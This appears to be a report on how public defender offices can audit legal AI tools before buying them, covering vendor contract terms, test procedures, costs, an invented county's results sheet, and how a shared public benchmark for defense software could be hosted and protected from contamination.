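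A line in the order form permitting the tests might not be enough. Under Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026), the usage policy and the terms of outside model suppliers override the order form where they conflict. The company can change the policy by posting a new version, and suppliers can change their terms too, according to its page of supplier terms. A county may not see these terms in the pages it signs. For example, an order form from Thomson Reuters (2025) for one county attorney's office incorporates the AI terms by web link. An office should ask for a signed amendment that permits the tests, overrides the usage policy and confirms that the model suppliers agree.

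The terms of a free trial can restrict the audit. Harvey's *Evaluation Terms of Service* (2026) forbid users to collect output by automated means, so a script that submits 300 leak attempts and saves the answers could break them. Entering the attempts by hand would take staff ten hours at two minutes each. The trial covers general legal research but leaves out custom workflows and some research modules, so the office might not be testing the product it would buy. The terms also ban personally identifiable genetic data, which could include a DNA report in a case file.

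Harvey's trial terms do not explicitly ban benchmarking or publishing results, but they incorporate an acceptable use policy and other documents that an office would also have to read. API suppliers' rules need the same attention, because Davidson, Muir and colleagues found that they vary substantially among five major suppliers (*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, 2026).

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that courts have compelling reasons not to enforce many such restrictions, partly because they discourage good-faith research. That argument is little help to an office in the middle of an audit, because Harvey can end a trial of its product immediately if it believes the user is not acting in good faith, before a court could rule.

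### What to demand when a test is impossible

An office that cannot run a test needs a promise or a record from the vendor instead. The buyer of a finished product cannot measure memorization, so it needs a ban on training. Harvey's ban is safer than Thomson Reuters' because it covers any AI model, while Thomson Reuters' covers only generative and foundation models.

A defender's office buying a commercial tool usually can't see passages that the search retrieved but the answer left out, so it should ask for a test account with search logs. If it can't read the vendor's hidden instructions to the model, it can ask to see them under a confidentiality agreement and to be told when they change. Thomson Reuters reserves the right to use prompts and outputs to evaluate its AI, with automated safeguards to exclude sensitive ones. Customers can't check those safeguards, so a defender should ask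 the company to exclude the office's account entirely.

After an update, the office can no longer run the old version for comparison. The procurement guide in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) calls for notice of any system change, revalidation after updates, and a right to refuse updates that change the system's risks. A vendor that serves every customer from one system may be unable to keep a single county on an old version. The right to refuse is then of little use unless the office can also end the contract, which the guide recommends allowing for convenience, poor performance or concerns about rights. For systems with substantial risks, the guide also recommends independent validation and audit rights for outside experts.

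Offices shouldn't expect a standard state contract to include these terms. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Transparency provisions, including audit rights, made up 5.3% of the total, while fairness and accountability provisions made up about 2.4%. These percentages don't show how many contracts had at least one such provision.

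### The order of work

For a finished product, the office should put the cheapest checks and the ones most likely to rule the tool out first:

1. Read every linked document and get written permission to test and to publish the results.
2. Open a trial account, load only public and invented files, and confirm that it has the features the office would buy.
3. Trace where files go, then test deletion and the separation between cases.
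4. Run the leak tests, then the bias tests, then the tasks.
5. Sign a contract that includes the missing promises, and only then load anonymized closed cases.
6. Let a few lawyers use the tool on live cases, then decide, recording the version and date.
7. Repeat a short test after every update.

With an API, the office first chooses a model version and agrees with the supplier on how long it keeps data. The office's programmer then builds the search and writes the instructions, so the audit tests the office's own work as well as the model. If the supplier's terms allow it, a script can run every item overnight. The office should rerun the full test on a replacement model before the supplier retires the old one.

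To audit an open model, staff first set up a server. They download the model, record the file's checksum (a code that changes if the file does), disconnect the server from the network and test the model on the invented case files. They can move to closed cases early because no data leaves the building. Only the office decides when to update, but a new search model or a different compression setting also counts as an update.

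Alder County's short test has 30 questions, 60 leak attempts and 50 pairs of police reports, and takes about nine hours per tool. If the model itself has changed, the office repeats all 300 leak attempts, because a tool that leaks nothing in 60 attempts could still have a leak rate of up to 5%.

The county also asks the commercial product the same 30 questions every month, in case the vendor has changed something without notice. It chose questions that the product had answered correctly every time. If a change made the product fail one in ten such questions, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A single failure may be ordinary variation, so staff rerun the question before they contact the vendor.

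### How good open models are, and what fits in an office

On December 3, 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open model was about six months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

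Other estimates of the gap are similar. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Open models' public scores may therefore overstate their ability, which is a good reason to test on files that no developer has seen.

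A small office can't run the models behind these headlines. A model's size is its number of parameters, which are mostly weights, and the memory it needs is roughly:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 24 GB | 6 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB |
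| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

Based on the size the investor Tunguz gives for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, Ergo would need at least seven H100s, data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even at four bits and not counting memory for the text it processes. An office with one ordinary graphics card has to use a model like Gemma, which is probably much more than six months behind.

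Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, but four can represent only 16. If those 16 are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.33. Billions of these small changes shift the probabilities of possible next words. The most probable word usually stays the same, but if "never" has a probability of 51% and "ever" has 49%, a small shift can swap them, and the model then continues its answer from the wrong word.

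OmniEye, the police video system, shows why an office must test the compressed version of a model. Keita and colleagues fitted Gemma 4 12B onto a 16-gigabyte card by using a version trained to work at four bits. They kept the parts that take in sound and images at higher precision, because compressing those parts after training made them less accurate. But they ran their test on 993 Rochester recordings with the uncompressed model on two H100s, so the results don't establish how well the compressed model would perform on the smaller card.

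Alder County runs an open language model compressed to four bits. To check whether compression makes the model less accurate, the county rents a server and gives the uncompressed version the same 100 questions about invented case files. (All the county's results here are invented.) The uncompressed version answers 86 correctly, and the compressed version answers 82. There are ten questions that only one version answers correctly, seven of them by the uncompressed version. Two equally accurate versions would split ten such questions at least that unevenly about 34% of the time, so this is weak evidence that compression reduced accuracy. The county records the score of 82 because its lawyers would use the compressed version.

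Speed is another limit. Keita and colleagues' compressed model wrote about nine tokens per second, and a shortcut made it 1.48 times as fast. Assuming each 30-second window of video needs a 500-token description, an hour of footage takes about an hour and a half to process. One California office had 620 hours of footage per lawyer per year. At that rate, Alder County's 20 lawyers would need three such machines, each running about 17 hours a day.

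### What the audit costs

Staff time is by far the largest cost. These estimates are in hours and rest on assumed times, not on records of real audits.

| Work | Small office: 20 lawyers, two tools | Statewide office: 500 lawyers, four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and contracts | 40 | 120 |
| Preparing test files | 200 | 600 |
| Setting up and running the tools | 60 | 200 |
| Grading | 127 | 760 |
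| Measuring time saved | 200 | 800 |
| Total | 627 (78 days) | 2,480 (310 days) |
| Hours per lawyer in the office | 31 | 5 |

The grading estimate for the small office allows five minutes for each of 200 answers, two minutes for each of 800 summaries and 97 video events, and one minute for each of 3,800 search records, 600 leak attempts and 400 transcribed statements. The statewide office runs three times as many items on each tool and uses 24 lawyers instead of 12 in each time trial. Guha and colleagues point out that the work of hand grading can grow in proportion to the number of systems tested, so ruling out weak candidates early saves the most work.

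At an assumed $80 an hour, the small audit costs about $50,000 in staff time and the statewide audit about $200,000. Repeating the short test on two tools after each of four updates a year adds 72 hours.

Computing costs are much lower. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's API price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, the small office would pay $120 to send 800 requests three times each, assuming 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. Having the model read all 100,000 records in the test collection once, at 400 tokens each, would add $80. The statewide office would pay about $1,800 for four models at the same price. Audio and video would cost extra, and a desktop computer with a 16-gigabyte card might cost $3,000, which is also an assumption.

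Few small offices can spare 78 days. Alder County could save about 100 hours by running the time trial on only one tool, and avoid much of the preparation by borrowing test files from another office. Subscriptions are a separate expense. *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data* reports that limited funding has often kept statewide offices from buying JusticeText.

### Alder County's results sheet

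| Requirement | Pass mark | Commercial product | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files that search still finds | 0 of 20 | 3: fail | 0: pass |
| Leaks | 0 of 300 | 0: pass | 0: pass |
| Transcription: meaning kept | 95% | 96.5%: pass | 95.5%: pass |
| Transcription: gap between dialects | 5 points at most | 3: pass | 7: fail |
| Search: relevant records found | 90% | 89%: fail | 93%: pass |
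| Search: helpful records found | 90% | 78%: fail | 90%: pass |
| Questions: correct answers | 85% | 91%: pass | 82%: fail |
| Summaries: gap between names | 5 points at most | 6: fail | 1: pass |
| Questions: time saved | 20% | 28%: pass | 14%: fail |
| Video: events found | 90% | 67.5%: fail | 60%: fail |

The sheet has no combined score. The product averages 86.0% on transcription, overall search, questions and video, compared with 82.6% for the open model, but it also kept text from three deleted files and missed nine of the 40 records that would help a client. To include those failures in one number, the office would have to decide how many correct answers make up for a leaked secret, even though better search results for one client don't help the client whose secret leaked. The office also doesn't need an overall winner, because it can use different tools for different tasks.

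The office wanted a 20% time saving on every task but tested for it only on questions. It also never checked search or video for gaps between client groups. It treats a missing result as a reason to limit use to a trial.

Alder County chooses the open model for searching documents because it met both marks. Lawyers will try it on live cases, keeping the case files on the office's server. They will log their time, because nearly two-thirds of the records the model flags are irrelevant. They will also check whether it finds records in different dialects equally well.

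The commercial product is the better choice for transcription, but the office won't use it on client calls until the vendor fixes deletion and a repeat test finds nothing left behind. Meanwhile, staff will test another open speech model. If that model meets both marks first, the office will try it instead, since the recordings would never leave the building.

Neither tool passes the audit for answering questions about case files. The commercial product is accurate and fast enough, but its summaries too often made people with Black-associated names sound threatening. The office counts that against its answers too, because summaries and answers are both prose about a client. The open model's main weakness may be fixable, since the placement test showed that most of its failures came from the search. The county will replace the search model and run the questions again.

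Both tools also fail on video, so lawyers will keep watching the footage they watch now. The office would still like to use one on the footage that nobody opens, where finding 60% of events would be better than finding none. Lowering the 90% mark after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance, so Alder County writes a new dated plan for unwatched footage. Under that plan, a tool passes only if it helps a lawyer find more events per hour than watching without it would. The office tests the open model first because the product can't yet receive client files.

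## Who could build and maintain a public benchmark

Alder County's audit would take its staff about 627 hours, and the next county to consider the same tools would have to start again. A public benchmark would let offices share much of that work. But someone has to pay for it, write the tasks, replace outdated ones and run the tests.

### What each kind of organization would bring

Guha and colleagues compare four kinds of organization that could test legal AI.

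| | What they know | What they can afford | How they might distort the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Their own products, but often not how clients use them | The most money and technical staff | Choosing easy tasks and publishing only good results |
| Buyers, such as law firms | The work and the files | Varies widely | Choosing tasks that suit the richest members and keeping results private |
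| Academics | How to run a rigorous test | Small projects, often without access to the products | Testing whatever data is easy to get, then moving on |
| Public bodies | What the public needs | Little without new funding | Setting weak tests for lack of technical staff |

Vendors could make any of the six choices behind a score in ways that favor their own products. Even an honest vendor may test the wrong things, because confidentiality rules can stop it from seeing how clients use its product.

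Law firms know the work better, but a firm that finds the best tool has a reason to hide it from its rivals. Firms could form a consortium to fund a benchmark, but the largest members would probably steer the benchmark toward business transactions and away from the work of public interest lawyers.

Academics have no product to sell, although they can have financial ties to companies that do. Two of the paper's six authors disclose past or present work for AI companies. Journals usually require researchers to publish their test data, which spoils it for later tests. Researchers also get little academic credit for testing new products on an old benchmark.

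Public bodies have the broadest mandate, but the courts and bar associations that regulate lawyers lack AI expertise. A national test of legal advice would also need constant revision, because the right answer to a question about eviction, for example, can differ between counties and change from year to year.

### How public defense differs

Local law matters much less for discovery. A driver's refusal of a search comes at the same point in a recording no matter which state's law applies, so offices across the country could share most of a discovery benchmark.

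Defender offices also don't compete for clients, so they have less reason than law firms to keep results to themselves. Their main obstacle is a shortage of staff and money, and sharing test files would help with that. If 20 offices like Alder County each spent 200 hours preparing their own files, they would use 4,000 hours. One shared set might take 600 hours, plus an assumed 40 hours for each office to add local material, for a total of 1,400.

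Unlike most law firms, defender offices always face the same kind of opponent, and prosecutors could read the benchmark's results. A prosecutor who knew that an office's tool often missed text in bad scans would know which evidence the defense was likely to overlook. A former client might also cite a published weakness to argue that the lawyer's work was inadequate. The benchmark could reduce these risks by publishing scores for each product without listing the offices that use it. This would not always work, because some court orders already require defenders to tell the prosecution which tool they want to use.

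Defenders may also distrust a government host. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in public defense about the forensic software that police and prosecutors use. Several felt that the forensic labs they had dealt with sided with prosecutors. One described labs that told prosecutors when the defense asked to rerun the software, which could reveal the defense's strategy. A public body may suit Guha and colleagues' general case, but this benchmark's host should not answer to law enforcement and should keep defenders' questions confidential.

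### NIST's face recognition tests

Guha and colleagues propose a different arrangement for each of three budgets. With plenty of money, one independent institution could do everything, as NIST has done for face recognition since 1994.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) describes a NIST test that is free and open to any organization in the world. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, without the source code. NIST first checks that the program gives the same output on NIST's computers as on the developer's, then runs it on images NIST chooses. NIST posts results for every program that completes the test, under the developer's name.

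The rules of NIST's face recognition test make cheating difficult. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST supplies no training images and normally accepts one submission from each developer every four months, partly to limit how fast developers can tune their programs to the test. Programs may not contact any server, and if a program tries to, NIST stops all of that organization's tests and deletes its reports.

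NIST also reports error rates by population group, and in 2019 it published a study of demographic differences across nearly 200 algorithms. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) describes these differences as persistent in the September 2026 results, so regular testing has kept the problem visible but has not solved it.

Running the software on the host's own machines would be the hardest part to copy. A face recognition program can run there without a network connection, but most legal AI products run on their vendors' servers. To test one, the host has to give the vendor a copy of the hidden files. The host would need a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping the files or training on them, and would still have to replace the files often. Open models avoid this problem because the host can run them offline.

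Grading by hand would also cost far more than comparing faces automatically. A cheap first round could reduce that cost by screening out weak products. NIST now requires new entrants to its database search test to reach a minimum accuracy at comparing pairs of faces (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

### A consortium or a single grant

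An institution with perhaps a tenth of the money could coordinate a consortium instead of doing all the work itself. Guha and colleagues point to the Legal Track, which tested document searches on the Enron emails, and to MLPerf, which universities and large companies started in 2018 to measure the speed of machine learning hardware. In their plan, public bodies would lead the choice of tasks, academics would design the tests, law firms would provide money and graders, and developers would give technical help.

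Defenders should choose the tasks for a public defense benchmark, because they know which mistakes would hurt a client, but a state or a foundation would have to pay for it. Bar associations could give lawyers credit toward their required continuing education for grading answers, as Guha and colleagues suggest. This would suit defenders, who could grade answers instead of attending a course.

Defender offices have little reason to delay publishing a benchmark, whereas a consortium of law firms might do so to keep other firms from benefiting for free. Small defender offices would lose the most from a delay. The bigger risk for defender offices is that statewide offices with technical staff would write all the tasks and leave out what a rural office needs, such as a test of tools that run on one cheap computer.

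At a tenth of the consortium's budget, the best option is a grant for one narrow test. A university could use it, for example, to build the staged arrests with and without a Miranda warning. Guha and colleagues recommend giving priority to tools that affect access to justice. Their main concern is people who ask chatbots for legal advice, but the reasoning also applies to defender offices that cannot afford their own tests. However, a single grant pays for a benchmark only once, and nobody is responsible for testing next year's products.

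### Why vendors stay out, and what buyers could require

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the largest legal research companies, did not opt in to Vals AI's 2025 study of legal research products and gave no reason, according to Legal Tech Monitor. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Its spokesperson said the study was not designed for enterprise AI tools, which may be a fair objection, but vLex raised it only after agreeing to the test.

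Vendors in Vals AI's first study, in February 2025, could withdraw from one task or the whole study at any time before publication, according to Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms*. Harvey withdrew from a task on searching company filings, and vLex withdrew from one on building chronologies, which defenders would especially want tested. LexisNexis withdrew its product from every part of the study covered in the February report.

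When weak products withdraw from a benchmark, the market looks better than it is. Suppose five products score 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, for an average of 70%. If the two weakest withdraw, the published average rises to 75%, though no product has improved. Vendors can also choose which studies to advertise. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* promotes its product's strong results in the first Vals study.

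Developers enter NIST's tests voluntarily too, but they have a commercial reason to do so. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* reports that buyers often expect a NIST evaluation and sometimes require one in the contract. Buyers of defense software could create the same pressure by requiring a vendor to:

- enter the version it intends to sell
- accept publication before it sees the score
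- repeat the test after major updates
- allow the office to run and publish its own tests.

A 20-lawyer office has little power to insist that vendors publish benchmark results, but a state buying for 500 lawyers has more, and several counties could buy together. Requiring results too early might leave an office with one bidder or none. Buyers could start by giving extra points to vendors with published results, then require results once enough products have them.

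Such a requirement would also fill a gap in current advice. Clark's suggested criteria for choosing a vendor include security, contract terms, financial stability and customer support, but not measured performance.

### Published and hidden test files

Anyone can check public test files for mistakes, but developers can also train on them. Guha and colleagues describe benchmarks that became unusable after developers collected the test files from the web along with other training data.

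Hidden files prevent most of this contamination, but outsiders have to trust the host's answer key. Hidden files can also become less useful even if no one sees them, because developers learn a little about what works from every score. Chatbot Arena, the public ranking of chatbots, let a few favored companies test many versions privately and release only the best.

That practice can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a product's true accuracy is 80% on a hidden test of 400 questions. Its score would typically vary by about two points:

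√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02

If a company entered ten equally good versions whose scores varied independently, the highest score would average about 83%. A host can prevent this by limiting entries and publishing every result.

### A split design

A defense benchmark could combine the two approaches by publishing some files and hiding the rest. The host would create one pool of invented case files and staged recordings, then choose the public ones at random so that both parts are equally difficult on average. Developers and defenders could use the public files to learn the format and challenge the grading. Only scores on the hidden files would count toward the ranking.

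A product that scores much higher on the public questions than on the hidden ones may have been trained on the public ones. In an invented example, a product correctly answers 92 of 100 public questions (92%) and 324 of 400 hidden ones (81%). The 11-point gap has an approximate 95% interval of 4 to 18 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The public questions could still be easier, but then most other products should show a similar gap.

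Each year, the host could retire a third of the hidden files, publish them with their answers, and write replacements. No file would stay in use for more than three years, and outsiders could eventually check every question. A vendor could still train on a hidden file it had received during a test, but that file would affect scores only until it was retired.

New files may be harder or easier than old ones, so the host should keep an unchanged open model for comparison. Suppose this model scores 80% on the old files and 74% on the new ones, while a commercial product falls from 90% to 78%. The open model's six-point drop suggests that the new files are harder. The product dropped 12 points, and the host would need to investigate whether the other six could come from training on the old files or from a worse update.

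Leak and bias tests can be more open, because the host can publish the method and still generate new markers for the leak tests and new names for each pair of police reports in every run. A vendor could still train its product to recognize the format, so the host would also need to vary the wording and the kind of document.

Real client files should stay out of both parts when the host tests commercial products. Search models ranked in much the same order on New Jersey's anonymized public copy as on the private data, which suggests that public material can be realistic enough to compare tools. To test open models, a defender office could keep its closed cases on its own server, run the host's software there and report only the scores.

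### Why a good evaluation may go unused

The defenders whom Jin and Salehi interviewed between December 2022 and August 2023 were trying to challenge software the government used for facial recognition, gunshot detection and interpreting DNA mixtures. Some found the published evaluations too different from their cases. One had seen no big-city test of a widely used gunshot detector, where tall buildings and traffic noise might cause errors. Another thought developers tested DNA software on simpler mixtures than those in real cases. Many of the available studies came from groups with a financial or professional interest in the software.

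Better studies would not have removed the other barriers. When police used facial recognition to find a suspect and then had a witness pick the same person from a set of photographs, prosecutors presented only the witness's identification in court. Because the software's result was not trial evidence, defenders could not get a hearing on its reliability. NIST had published error rates by population group three years before the first interviews, but these defenders had no hearing at which to use them.

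In other cases, prosecutors withdrew the software evidence or offered a good plea deal just as the defense was about to examine the software. This helped the client but left the next defender knowing no more about it. Participants also described judges who deferred to police and prosecutors, jurors who treated a computer's result as certain, and a shortage of independent experts.

An office choosing its own tool doesn't need a judge's permission to use a benchmark, so these courtroom barriers matter mainly when defenders use the scores to challenge a prosecutor's tool. But both uses would be harder if the test files didn't resemble the office's cases or if too few people could interpret the results. Participants valued colleagues who could explain technical findings to lawyers, though few offices could pay for them. Stammbach and Henderson suggest that each office start by appointing an AI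 officer, who could also help the office buy from vendors. The benchmark could make the officer's job easier by describing the recordings in each test and listing errors by type, along with the score.

### Current efforts and shared audits

Several organizations are already doing parts of this work. In July 2026, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers announced that its AI task force would provide training, model policies and other resources for offices of every size, though the announcement does not mention a benchmark (NACDL, 2026). Clark's white paper for the association recommends sharing vendor evaluations to reduce the burden on individual offices. The National Association for Public Defense also held a session in July 2026 on developing a framework for comparing AI tools.

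Vendors have begun to offer guidance on choosing AI tools. Reduct, which sells video software, held a session for 35 public defense leaders in Texas on choosing safe ones, according to Reduct (2026). The speaker, a company employee with more than 30 years in public defense, gave a similar course for the national association of defense lawyers. Reduct's *Ethical Cloud and AI Vendor Selection for Criminal Defenders* lists useful subjects, including data retention and conflicts of interest. But a company that sells to defenders has an interest in which criteria they use, so it should not set the benchmark's tasks or pass marks.

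The partnership between Princeton and New Jersey's public defender is the closest to a working model because it has already produced a public test of legal search, though not of discovery. NIST has experience with both legal search and hidden tests, but Guha and colleagues write that recent government cuts have made it a less likely host. Courts have mostly responded to AI with disclosure rules that treat very different tools alike, perhaps because judges have little information about how each performs.

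Offices could start sharing audits before anyone funds a benchmark.

| Part of the audit | What a second office could reuse |
|---|---|
| Contracts and the path of client files | The first office's notes, after checking them against its own contract |
| Deletion and separation between cases | The instructions, but not the results, because settings differ |
| Leaks | The method with new markers; the results only for the same version and settings |
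| Transcription, search, questions and video | The test files, and the scores for the same version and settings |
| Time saved | The design of the trial, since results depend on how each office works |

Each shared result should include the product's version, its settings and the date of the test. Offices should also share failed audits, because a collection of only successes would mislead buyers, just as a study would if the weakest vendors had withdrawn from it.
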